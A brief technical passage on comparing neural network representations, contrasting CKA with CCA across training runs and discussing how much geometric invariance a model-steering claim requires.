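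Some geometry recurs across training runs. Kornblith and colleagues found that CKA reveals consistent relationships between the layers of image classifiers trained from different random starting weights, while CCA does not. This fits their observation that such networks end up with similar large principal components. Weight decay is one likely cause, because its penalty is lower in some coordinates than in others.

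A study's claim determines how much invariance it needs. Engineers who steer one model can use any direction that works in that model, and the angles and lengths measured in it are legitimate evidence for finding one. If they expect the same geometry in a retrained model, they have to measure it there too.
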